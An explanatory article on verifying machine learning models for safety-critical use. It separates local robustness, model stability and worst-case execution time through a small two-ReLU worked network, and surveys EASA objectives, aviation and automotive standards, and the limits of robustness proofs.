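# Local robustness, model stability and execution time: three separate properties to verify in machine learning models

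## Neural networks, formal properties and a small worked network

Formal verification of a machine learning model means proving mathematically that the model, or the program that runs it, has a stated property. Such proofs are most useful to developers where a failure can injure people, as in aircraft and cars. High accuracy on sample inputs is encouraging, but it does not establish how the model behaves on all other inputs.

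A model is locally robust at a given input if its decision stays the same when that input changes slightly. It is stable if ordinary noise on its inputs changes its output by only a limited amount. Its program has a known worst-case execution time if someone has established the longest it can take to produce a result. Proving one of these three properties does not in general prove another.

### A network as a function

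A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The inputs might be pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and the outputs might be scores for the possible answers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a network as a graph of nodes. Each node takes numbers from earlier nodes, performs one simple operation and passes the result on.

A neural network consists mostly of two operations. A weighted sum multiplies each incoming number by a constant (a weight), adds up the products and adds one more constant. An activation function then transforms the result nonlinearly. The most popular one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so without activation functions a network of any depth could compute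 only a weighted sum, whose graph is flat. With enough ReLUs, a network can approximate any continuous function.

The running example from here on has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLUs:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
- y = h1 - h2

An alarm sounds if y is above 0. At the input (1, 0.5), the first sum is 1.5 and the second is 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, y = 1.5 - 0.5 = 1, and the alarm sounds. At (1, -0.5), the first sum is 0.5 and the second is 1.5, so y = -1 and the alarm does not sound.

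A person chose the weights in this example, which are all 1 or -1. In a real network, a learning algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a set of training examples. This makes learned models harder to verify than conventional software, whose behaviour an engineer can usually work out from its design and source code. Khlaaf and Ryan point out in *Verification of the learned model* that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Verification therefore has to start from the finished weights.

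### The function and the program

"The model" can mean either the trained model or the inference model, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls them in its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. (EASA has since proposed detailed specifications.) The trained model is the function with fixed weights that training produces. The inference model is that function after engineers adapt it to the target platform, which is the processor, memory and system software of the actual device.

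To adapt the trained model, engineers first convert it by removing the parts used only for training, turning the weights into constants, and often changing the file format. Then they optimise it, for instance by switching to fixed-point arithmetic or using convolution algorithms that need fewer multiplications. Finally, they build the result into software or hardware. EASA expects the developer to check each transformation for its effect on the model's behaviour.

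The equations in the three-line example do not specify whether to compute h1 or h2 first. Albarghouthi notes that, in general, a network's graph determines which data each node needs, while a program must also specify the order of operations. The equations also do not specify how many bits the processor uses to store x1 + x2. Real numbers have unlimited precision, but processors round. For this reason, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, treat the network on paper and the network on the device as different mathematical objects. They argue that existing verification methods address the one on paper.

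A function such as y = h1 - h2 has no execution time until there is a program that computes it and a processor to run that program.

### Properties, and the sets they range over

A formal property is a claim about every case in a defined set. Albarghouthi writes such claims as a precondition, which defines the inputs covered, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. One of his examples is for a network that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. The precondition is that the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly, while one's own aircraft is flying fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500, so that the network does not react strongly to a distant aircraft.

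This is a much weaker requirement than that the network always be right. Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture show a cat, which is why people train a network to recognise one. Developers can specify particular things the network must or must not do, but choosing them is hard. Albarghouthi is among those who think that specifying is harder than verifying. Khlaaf and Ryan are more pessimistic about the camera and lidar systems of autonomous vehicles, whose specifications they regard as unsuited to this kind of formalisation.

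The properties discussed here use two kinds of set. The larger is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions and inputs for which the model is meant to work. EASA's definition covers the operating parameters with their ranges and distributions, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For the small network, the ODD is a box in which x1 runs from 0 to 2 and x2 from -1 to 1.

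The small one is a perturbation set, which contains a given input and the altered versions of it that a claim must cover. Deciding which altered versions belong requires a distance between inputs. The usual choice is the largest change to any single coordinate, called the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Moving from (1, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.3) changes x1 by 0.1 and x2 by 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. Epsilon (ε) usually stands for the greatest distance allowed. All inputs within ε = 0.2 of (1, 0.5) form a square, with x1 between 0.8 and 1.2 and x2 between 0.3 and 0.7.

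This distance is appealing partly because it is convenient. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that simple linear constraints express it exactly, and the solvers behind many verification tools accept such constraints. The distance matches human judgement less well. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 0.1. Turning a single white pixel black gives a distance of 1, the largest possible, though a person would hardly care. Khlaaf and Ryan list the difficulty of defining meaningful neighbourhoods as one of the standing limits of this kind of verification.

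### Testing, proof and counterexamples

Suppose a developer claims that y never exceeds 1.5 in the ODD of the small network, and tests the claim on four inputs. The output is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0.5), -2 at (2, -1) and 1.5 at (1, 0.75), so all four tests pass. The claim is still false, because the output at (1, 1) is 2. An input like this, which meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim.

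More tests would probably have found it here, since there are only two inputs. But Albarghouthi's standard image example, a handwritten digit, has 784 pixels. If each pixel may get brighter or darker by up to 0.1, testing every combination of just those two extremes would take 2 to the power 784 images, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros.

A proof avoids this problem by covering whole regions of inputs at once. To prove the corrected claim that y never exceeds 2 in the ODD, we can divide the inputs into four cases, because each ReLU either passes its sum through or outputs zero. Within each case, y is a simple formula.

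| x1 + x2 | x1 - x2 | y | Why y is at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2 × x2 | x2 is at most 1 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | x1 is no larger than x2, which is at most 1 |
| zero or negative | positive | x2 - x1 | y is negative |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | y is 0 |

The four rows cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the ODD, so the claim is true for every input, including those never tested.

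### Sound and complete verifiers

Networks of useful size are too large to check by hand, so people use a verifier, a program that takes a network and a property and searches for a proof or a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier as a function that returns 1 if it proves the property, -1 if it finds a counterexample, and 0 if it does neither.

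A verifier is sound if it never returns "true" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Szász and colleagues require only that a complete verifier prove every true property, but the two definitions are equivalent for a sound verifier that always finishes, since any property it cannot prove must be false.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete in the sense of Szász and colleagues, because a true property has no counterexamples, but it is not sound. Testing has the same flaw, as the four passing tests above show. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) treats a test suite as a verifier that accepts any program that passes, and classifies it as unsound.

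Most fast verifiers give up completeness. For example, a verifier might check the claim that y is at most 2 by bounding the two ReLUs separately. Over the ODD, x1 + x2 lies between -1 and 3, so h1 lies between 0 and 3. The same ranges hold for x1 - x2 and h2. These bounds allow y to be as large as 3 - 0 = 3, so the verifier has to return "unknown" although the claim is true. The bound of 3 combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, and no single input produces both. *FAME* (2026) explains that, in general, bounds that enclose the true values make a verifier sound but can be too loose to prove a true claim.

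*Propose, Solve, Verify* cites a 1953 theorem that no general-purpose analysis of programs can be both sound and complete. The theorem does not apply to networks of weighted sums and ReLUs, which are much simpler than programs in general. They compute outputs from inputs without open-ended loops, so a verifier can in principle check every combination of ReLU cases, as in the table. Checking them all can take a very long time, because two ReLUs give four combinations and 300 give up to 2 to the power 300. Complete verifiers use shortcuts to avoid most of that work, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

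Verification is easier over a small set of inputs because there are fewer cases to check. Close to (1, 0.5), both sums in the small network stay positive, so three of the four cases never arise. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* reported in 2017 that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could handle networks of several hundred nodes for claims around a single input, but only a few dozen nodes for claims over a large domain. Tools have improved a lot since then, but larger domains still tend to leave more cases to check.

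An unsound verifier is worse than a slow one, because its users will trust a false result. The annual competition for these tools therefore penalises wrong results heavily. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong result. The organisers often do not know the right answer, so when tools give conflicting results, the tool that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. The organisers can check it with a single run of the network, but there is no comparably quick way to check that no counterexample exists.

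A verification tool's soundness needs evidence too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code has been formally proved, and reports soundness faults in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers. Soundness also applies only to the property as written, so a correct proof that y never exceeds 2 does not show that the output is safe for downstream equipment that fails at 1.8.

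### Three questions about the small network

**Local robustness** at (1, 0.5) means that the alarm stays on for every input in the perturbation set around that point. It is a property of the function on that set only. The exact value of y doesn't matter as long as it stays above 0.

**Model stability** concerns how far y can move under sensor noise. It is also a property of the function, but it applies anywhere in the ODD and measures the size of the movement, whether or not the alarm changes. EASA separately lists the stability of the learning algorithm, which is a property of the training procedure. It concerns whether training the network again on slightly different data would produce almost the same function. This can't be determined from the equations for h1, h2 and y, because they record the outcome of only one training run.

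The program's maximum execution time is a property of the inference model on its target platform. The small network needs two additions or subtractions, two comparisons with zero and one final subtraction. The function determines little more than this count. The rest depends on the compiled code, the processor, the contents of its memory when the program starts, and what else the device is running.

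## What each property guards against and what certification rules ask

Each of the three properties rules out a different kind of failure. The three cases below are hypothetical, but their tasks are realistic. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists runway monitoring, aircraft maintenance and drone collision avoidance among the uses of machine learning in aviation.

### Three failures

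Suppose an airliner is on final approach and a camera system is checking whether the runway is clear. A truck is on the runway, and the network correctly outputs "occupied". Then sunlight on the windscreen brightens the picture by 1 percent. A pilot would still see the truck, but the network's output changes to "clear" and the warning disappears. A proof of local robustness at the original picture would have ruled this out if the perturbation set included a 1 percent change in brightness.

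Suppose a network uses temperature and vibration readings to estimate how many more hours an engine part can safely fly. The temperature sensor is accurate to within half a degree. On Monday it reads 0.4 degrees too low, and the estimate is 900 hours. On Tuesday it reads 0.4 degrees too high, and the estimate is 500 hours, although the part has hardly changed. The airline replaces these parts when they have 200 hours left, so it would keep flying the part in both cases, and a test that checked only whether the decision changes would find no fault. But the network lacks model stability. The maintenance planner can't work with an estimate that moves by 400 hours because of sensor noise, and will probably stop trusting it.

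Instability causes harm faster in a control system. If an unstable network sets the position of a rudder, noise in its input moves the rudder, which changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the next sensor readings.

Finally, suppose a drone is flying towards a power line at 20 metres per second. Its avoidance network has 100 milliseconds to compute a turn and usually takes 40. But another program on the same processor is saving video and competing for memory, so the network takes 350 milliseconds. The turn is correct, but the drone has flown 5 metres further than its designers allowed for. Engineers who later run the same input on an idle processor will get the same turn in 40 milliseconds and find nothing wrong. A proof about which outputs the network gives for which inputs could not have prevented this failure, because it doesn't cover execution time.

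### What EASA expects of the trained model

EASA's 2024 concept paper has separate objectives for these concerns. Objectives with codes starting with LM cover learning and the trained model, while those starting with IMP cover the implementation, which is the inference model on its target platform. For most objectives, EASA describes the evidence it anticipates from the developer.

| Objective | Subject | Evidence EASA anticipates |
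|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Analysis of how training reacts to replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random starting weights and tuning choices |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Verification cases with input fluctuations such as sensor noise, at ordinary inputs, singular points, edge cases and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Test cases at singular points, edge cases and corner cases, plus out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs |
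| IMP-01 | Requirements for the implementation | Written requirements that include latency, WCET, memory and the allowed difference from the trained model's outputs |
| IMP-05 | Development of the software and hardware | Compliance with existing aviation guidance, which does not yet cover GPUs |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | The same kinds of verification cases as for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions | Test cases that include edge cases, corner cases and out-of-distribution inputs |

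An edge case has a rare value of one operating parameter, such as very heavy rain. A corner case has rare values of several parameters at once, such as heavy rain at dusk with low cloud. A singular point is a point where a function behaves irregularly. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the model's training data, though it may still be inside the ODD.

Under a preparatory objective, LM-02, the developer chooses and documents how to measure robustness and stability and what levels are acceptable, which EASA says will generally depend on the use. For stability, EASA adds that the size of the disturbance should be representative of the ODD. The maker of the engine-part network might therefore state that an error of half a degree may change the estimate by no more than 20 hours. Testing with errors of a hundredth of a degree would give a better result but would not meet EASA's condition,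 because the real sensor is much less accurate.

LM-12 is demanding because it applies to the whole ODD, while the evidence EASA describes for it consists of individual cases. Under a later objective, LM-16, the developer confirms that the stability checks covered the whole ODD. For the model's performance, EASA asks only that the evaluation cover all pairs of ODD parameters.

Covering every combination of two parameter ranges can take far fewer tests than covering every combination of all the parameters. An ODD with ten parameters, each divided into ten ranges, has 45 pairs of parameters and so 4,500 combinations of two ranges. Each test covers 45 of those combinations, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would take 10 billion tests, and the developer would still have to try different noise at each one. According to *Formulating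 a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use to meet its objectives.

None of the objectives in the table is specifically about local robustness. The closest is LM-13, which includes adversarial test cases. EASA describes these as cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the model's expected behaviour, and the slightly brightened runway picture could be one of them. The rest of LM-13 is about larger changes, such as snow and fog, and a model that handles those well can still fail on the brightened picture.

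Under LM-13, EASA also discusses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs like those produced by the verifiers in the previous section. In March 2024, it called them a promising way to meet the objective but said that, in the current state of research, they appear to be limited to local evaluations. A local evaluation covers the area around one input, whereas LM-12 applies to the whole ODD.

EASA also suggests using the same optimisation tools to imitate an adversary by searching for inputs that make the model fail. The developer then adds those inputs to the training data and retrains the model. This may well make the model more robust, but it changes the weights, so proofs about the old model no longer apply. EASA warns that going back to an earlier step can also invalidate the test data, in which case the developer needs a new, independent test set.

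EASA expected to refine its evidence for LM-13 with results from MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning applications. EASA chose drone collision avoidance, visual maintenance inspection and speech recognition for air traffic control as the project's trial cases. It also planned to draw on ForMuLA, a study of formal methods it did with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace.

Unlike LM-12 and LM-13, LM-11 concerns training and calls for an analysis rather than a verification. Suppose the developer of the engine-part network corrects 1 percent of the training labels and retrains the network. If the new network gives very different estimates for the same engines, the learning algorithm is unstable, even if sensor noise barely changes either network's estimates. EASA wants developers to manage such effects partly so they can show that the learning process is repeatable.

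### What EASA expects of the program on the device

Timing first appears in IMP-01, as one of the requirements the developer has to write down. EASA lists both latency, the delay between an input and its result, and WCET. The concept paper has no separate objective for verifying either, but IMP-11 has the developer test the inference model against all its requirements, first on the target platform and then with representative connections to the sensors and other equipment. These tests would probably catch a network that is always too slow, but they could easily miss the drone's 350 milliseconds unless someone happened to save video during the test.

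For the engineering, IMP-05 refers developers to guidance that EASA already publishes as "acceptable means of compliance" (AMC). AMC 20-115D covers software, AMC 20-152A covers electronic hardware and AMC 20-193 covers multicore processors. EASA considers this guidance sufficient for several kinds of chip, including those designed or configured for a single task.

EASA does not consider existing guidance sufficient for graphics processing units (GPUs), which many developers use to run neural networks because they do thousands of calculations in parallel. It says the guidance does not address their "very complex interference mechanisms" and "non-deterministic pipelining". Interference means that one task slows another by competing for a shared resource, as the video program did on the drone. Pipelining means starting new operations before earlier ones have finished, and if the order or timing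 of this overlap can vary, so can the total time. EASA says that GPUs and similar hardware will need their own guidance, so developers who choose a GPU have less guidance on timing than on any other part of the implementation.

IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness checks on the inference model because conversion and optimisation can change a model's behaviour. Under a further objective, IMP-06, developers show that these steps have not damaged the model's properties. EASA also has developers assess how differences between the training computer and the final platform might affect the model, but waives this step if they verify all the model's properties on the target platform.

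The repeated checks matter most when a company buys a model as a finished library. In that case, EASA drops LM-12 and LM-13 but keeps IMP-09 and IMP-10, so the stability evidence comes from the inference model alone. EASA's list of test cases for IMP-10 leaves out the adversarial inputs that appear under LM-13. The list is illustrative, but a company that followed it literally could approve a purchased model for robustness without testing it on any adversarial inputs.

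### Timing rules for conventional avionics and for cars

Aviation already has suitable rules for only one of the three properties, execution time. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that most airborne software follows DO-178C, a standard that both the European and the US authorities accept. Software gets an assurance level from A to E, depending on how serious a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, level C is for major failures and level D for minor ones.

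At levels A to C, developers following DO-178C have to consider worst-case execution time when they check the source code. They should also assess how the compiler and the hardware affect that time. They run tests on the target computer to find cases where the software misses its timing requirements. These checks make sense for a neural network because the inference model is a program like any other.

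DO-178C's methods for checking behaviour transfer less well to neural networks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how conventional software engineers trace each function to a documented requirement and examine how the system handles invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. With a neural network, they cannot trace a requirement to particular weights. Test coverage also loses its meaning. In ordinary code, it shows which branches no test has reached, but Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage.

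Multicore processors need extra timing rules because programs on different cores compete for memory and other shared resources. Under AMC 20-193, developers identify how software on one core can interfere with software on another, and verify that their countermeasures work. They must also show that every program has enough time to finish when all the software runs in its final configuration. Measuring the drone's network on an otherwise idle processor would not meet this requirement. Developers may examine programs separately only if they have first shown that the platform keeps the programs from interfering with one another.

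Carmakers follow a similar rule. ISO 26262, the general safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, requires developers to estimate an upper limit on the execution time, memory and communication capacity that their software needs. An estimate is weaker than a proof, though how much evidence a carmaker needs depends on the risk.

ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document, covers machine learning in vehicles. Fraunhofer IKS (2025), a German research institute, says it starts to close a gap by introducing AI-specific safety lifecycles and properties, and uses an AI-based motor control unit as its example. The safety consultancy exida (2025) lists data, verification and validation, safety analysis, and confidence in software tools among the document's chapters. Car developers, like aircraft developers, therefore have one set of rules for what is new about a learned model and another for the program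 that runs it.

### Where the rules stand in October 2026

EASA describes the 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. The paper is not law, but EASA can apply it to a particular aircraft project through a document agreed with the developer. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, report that EASA has already done this with several early applications.

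EASA (2026) released a draft replacement, Proposed Issue 03, in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also extends the guidance from systems that assist or cooperate with people to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

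Binding rules are further off. On 10 November 2025, EASA (2026) published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA wants to classify systems by how much authority they have and adjust the assurance requirements to the safety impact. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

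Developers also need an agreed method for meeting such requirements. The European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE) and SAE International, a US standards body, are writing one together. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

The target date for the standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, has slipped twice. An earlier EUROCAE working-group page gave 31 December 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 and noted that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. The group's current page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026 and supporting information due by June 2027.

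The August 2025 draft covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It went no higher than assurance level C, which left out levels A and B, where failure would be most dangerous. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the committee, which includes the authorities, had not agreed on initial guidance for those two levels, and that EASA too would at first accept no machine learning at them. The committee plans to add more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

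Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA was mainly worried about whether the standard would arrive in time to support its rulemaking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was concerned that the draft concentrated more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for specific characteristics of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. One such characteristic is "sensitivity", the change in output for a given disturbance of the input, which is close to what EASA calls model stability. A draft ISO/IEC standard, however, uses "stability" for output that does not change at all under specified disturbances.

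In the meantime, the FAA is proceeding case by case. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. It submitted test results and a description of the network, its ODD and its training data. The FAA approved a document that sets out how such evidence can meet the existing rules.

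## What local robustness means

A classifier is a network that chooses one of several classes, such as "clear" and "occupied" for a runway. It usually computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it chooses the same class for every input x' within ε of x. A claim that a network is "robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the input and the distance.

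### The margin and the robust radius

Verifiers usually work with the scores rather than with the chosen class. Suppose the network chooses class c at x. The margin of c over another class k is the score of c minus the score of k. The network is locally robust at x exactly when

score of c at x' − score of k at x' > 0

for every x' within ε of x and every class k other than c. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, treat this as a search for the smallest margin. A network that recognises ten digits has nine such margins to check, and the worst x' may be different for each. The verifier doesn't need the exact minimum. If it can show that a margin never drops below 0.1, that margin is positive and the verifier can move on to the next.

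The small network has two classes, alarm and no alarm. If "no alarm" has a fixed score of 0, the margin of "alarm" is y. In the square with ε = 0.2 around (1, 0.5), x2 is at least 0.3 and both sums stay positive, so y = 2 × x2. The smallest margin is therefore 0.6, so the alarm stays on throughout the square.

The robust radius at x is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different class. At (1, 0.5), this radius is exactly 0.5.

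- The radius is at least 0.5. For any ε below 0.5, x1 stays above 0.5 and x2 stays above 0, so x1 + x2 is positive. If x1 - x2 is also positive, then y = 2 × x2. Otherwise h2 is 0 and y = x1 + x2. Both are above 0.
- The radius is at most 0.5. The input (1, 0) is 0.5 away, both sums equal 1 there, and so y = 0 and the alarm is off.

For larger networks, the exact radius is often infeasible to compute. A proof of robustness for some ε shows that the radius is at least ε, and a counterexample shows that it is no greater than the counterexample's distance from the input.

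Targeted robustness means that no input within ε of x gets one particular unwanted class. It is useful when only one kind of mistake matters. Grese and Pasareanu's practical guidance, also titled *Verification of the learned model*, gives the example of a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. A developer could prove that an input classified as fast never becomes slow, while accepting that it may become medium. It is enough to show that the margin of "fast" over "slow" stays positive. The targeted radius is at least as large as the ordinary one and may be much larger.

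### Choosing the perturbation set

Most published proofs use the ℓ∞ distance, which limits the change to each pixel or sensor reading separately. A limit on the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes, restricts the total change but allows a large change to a few pixels. Around (1, 0.5), the Euclidean set is a circle instead of a square. Both have a radius of 0.5, because the nearest input with a different decision lies directly below the point.

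For images, the choice of distance makes a big difference. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) works out how far a proof for one distance carries over to another. Take a digit image with 784 pixels and a proof that covers every change of Euclidean length up to 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 1/28, or about 0.036, gives a length of 1, so if each pixel can change by more than that, the proof no longer covers every possible change. Conversely, a proof for per-pixel changes up to 0.1 does not cover a change of 0.2 to a single pixel.

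Neither distance measures rotation well. Turning a digit by a few degrees moves the edges of its strokes onto neighbouring pixels, some of which go from black to nearly white. A developer who cares about rotation can define the perturbation set directly, for instance as all rotations of up to 5 degrees. A set for brightness can likewise contain every picture made by adding the same amount to all the pixels. A proof that lets each pixel change by up to 0.01 also covers uniform brightening by 0.01, but a proof for uniform brightening does not cover a shadow across half the picture.

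Another approach is to simulate sensor faults. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe tools from the French research programme Confiance.ai that imitate electrical and thermal noise, blur from a vibrating camera, poor focus, and dead pixels or rows. These tools test a network rather than prove anything about it, and Awadid and Robert warn that formal proof may not be feasible for complex models. A proof would also require the developer to set a maximum noise level, which a test does not, because engineers usually model electrical noise with a bell curve, which has no largest value. The proof would not cover noise above that maximum.

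Snow and fog have no simple formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a second network to generate altered versions of a picture. They connect it to the classifier and prove that the class stays the same for every setting of the generator within a given range. They tried this with fog on small photographs and with blur, contrast and scale on handwritten digits. The proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so if it never produces a road sign half covered in snow, the proof leaves such signs out. When the verifier finds a counterexample, a person can look at the picture and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

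### When a robust answer is a bad one

A classifier that outputs "occupied" for every picture is robust at every input and for every ε, but it is useless. Cullen and colleagues use a constant classifier like this to show that robustness alone is no sign of quality.

A wrong answer can be robust. If a truck is on the runway and the network outputs "clear", a verifier may well prove that the output stays "clear" for every similar picture. The robust radius is the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, whether or not the original classification is right. Even a picture that an attacker has altered can have a large radius. Developers can discard such cases in testing because they know the right answers, but nobody has labelled the pictures taken during a landing approach, so a large radius there is no evidence that the runway is clear.

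The hardest case for the definition is an input near a true boundary between classes, where the answer ought to change. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a network proven robust to per-pixel changes of up to 0.4 on 87 percent of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers altered digits within that limit to look like other digits, then asked people to label them. An alteration counted as successful if more than 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new digit. Alterations made by a program succeeded 37 percent of the time, and those made by hand 88 percent. On the images altered by hand, the network agreed with people only 12 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The proofs were correct, but the network had kept its answer when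 it should have changed it.

A smaller ε would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no value is right as long as the distance fails to match human judgement. A small ε leaves out harmless changes that might fool the network, and a large one includes changes that matter. Designing a distance that matches human judgement perfectly is as hard as the original task, because a program could use it to classify any picture by finding the nearest labelled example.

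A stricter definition would require the answer to be correct, not just constant, throughout the perturbation set. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls this "exact-in-the-ball" robustness and notes that researchers have studied it much less. This definition would rule out the failures that Tramèr and colleagues found, but checking it requires a formula for the right answer to every altered picture, which developers do not have.

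### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

If a classifier accepts any real numbers as inputs, it can be robust at every input only if it always gives the same answer. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows this by considering two inputs that get different answers. The answer must change at some point on the straight line between them. There are inputs with different answers arbitrarily close to that point, so the classifier is not robust there for any ε above 0.

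In the small network's ODD, the alarm switches at x2 = 0. If ε = 0.2 and only altered inputs that stay in the ODD count, robustness fails wherever x2 is between −0.2 and 0.2. This strip takes up 20 percent of the ODD. Any alarm that switches has a boundary where robustness fails, so the strip isn't a defect.

Izza and Marques-Silva also trained a classifier with a single input on five examples. It classified all five correctly and switched class at about 0.6946. The nearest example was at 0.7, so anyone who checked only the examples would find the classifier robust for every ε up to about 0.0054. This shows that proofs at selected inputs don't establish robustness at all inputs. It doesn't support the broader conclusion that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so," because a proof about the input 0.7 remains true whatever happens at 0.6946.

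One response is to limit the claim to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, since those near a boundary will inevitably flip. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) takes this approach. Another response is to add an "uncertain" answer. If the small network's alarm were on for x2 above 0.1, off for x2 below -0.1 and "uncertain" in between, no change of 0.2 within the ODD could turn "on" into "off".

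### From proved test inputs to safe operation

Developers usually report robustness as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and at which a verifier proves it robust for a stated ε. If a network classifies 960 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the verifier proves robustness at 870 of those, the certified accuracy is 87 percent. At the other 90, the verifier either found a counterexample or stopped without an answer, so the share of pictures at which the network is both correct and robust may be higher than 87 percent. A program that searches for counterexamples gives an upper bound on that share, because it may miss some counterexamples.

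Now suppose the verifier succeeds at every one of N test inputs. To conclude that the system is safe in operation, the developer needs several further premises:

1. The proofs also hold for the program on the device.
2. The right answer does not change anywhere in the perturbation sets.
3. The perturbation sets contain the disturbances that will occur in service.
4. The results at the test inputs carry over to the inputs that will occur in service.
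5. Correct and robust decisions are enough to make the system safe.

None of these follows from the N proofs. Szász and colleagues dispute that the proofs hold on the device, and the right answer did change for the altered digits. The drone that turned too late shows that a correct decision may not be enough. Most of the debate is about whether results at test inputs also hold at other inputs, and about the choice of ε.

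**Coverage between the test inputs.** For the small network, 100 evenly spaced inputs with ε = 0.1 would cover the whole ODD. For a digit with 784 pixels, the perturbation set with ε = 0.1 around one image fills at most 0.2 to the power 784 of the space of possible images, or about 1 part in 10 to the power 548, so no realistic test set could cover the space. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but the gaps also contain real digits. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that provable neighbourhoods around the MNIST training images contained none of the test images. A new handwritten 1 can be further from every known 1 than a known 1 is from an altered image that fools the network.

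Researchers have responded by proving claims about larger regions. Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that groups similar inputs with the same label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. Once the model is in use, a monitor could check whether a new input falls in a verified region. Geng and colleagues define regions by which ReLUs are active instead of by distance. They look for an activation pattern that most training images of a digit share, and prove that the network gives that digit for every input with the pattern. Such patterns covered up to 84 percent of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that fix as few ReLUs as possible, since these cover more inputs. These methods improve coverage, but it is harder to know that every input in a larger region deserves the same answer.

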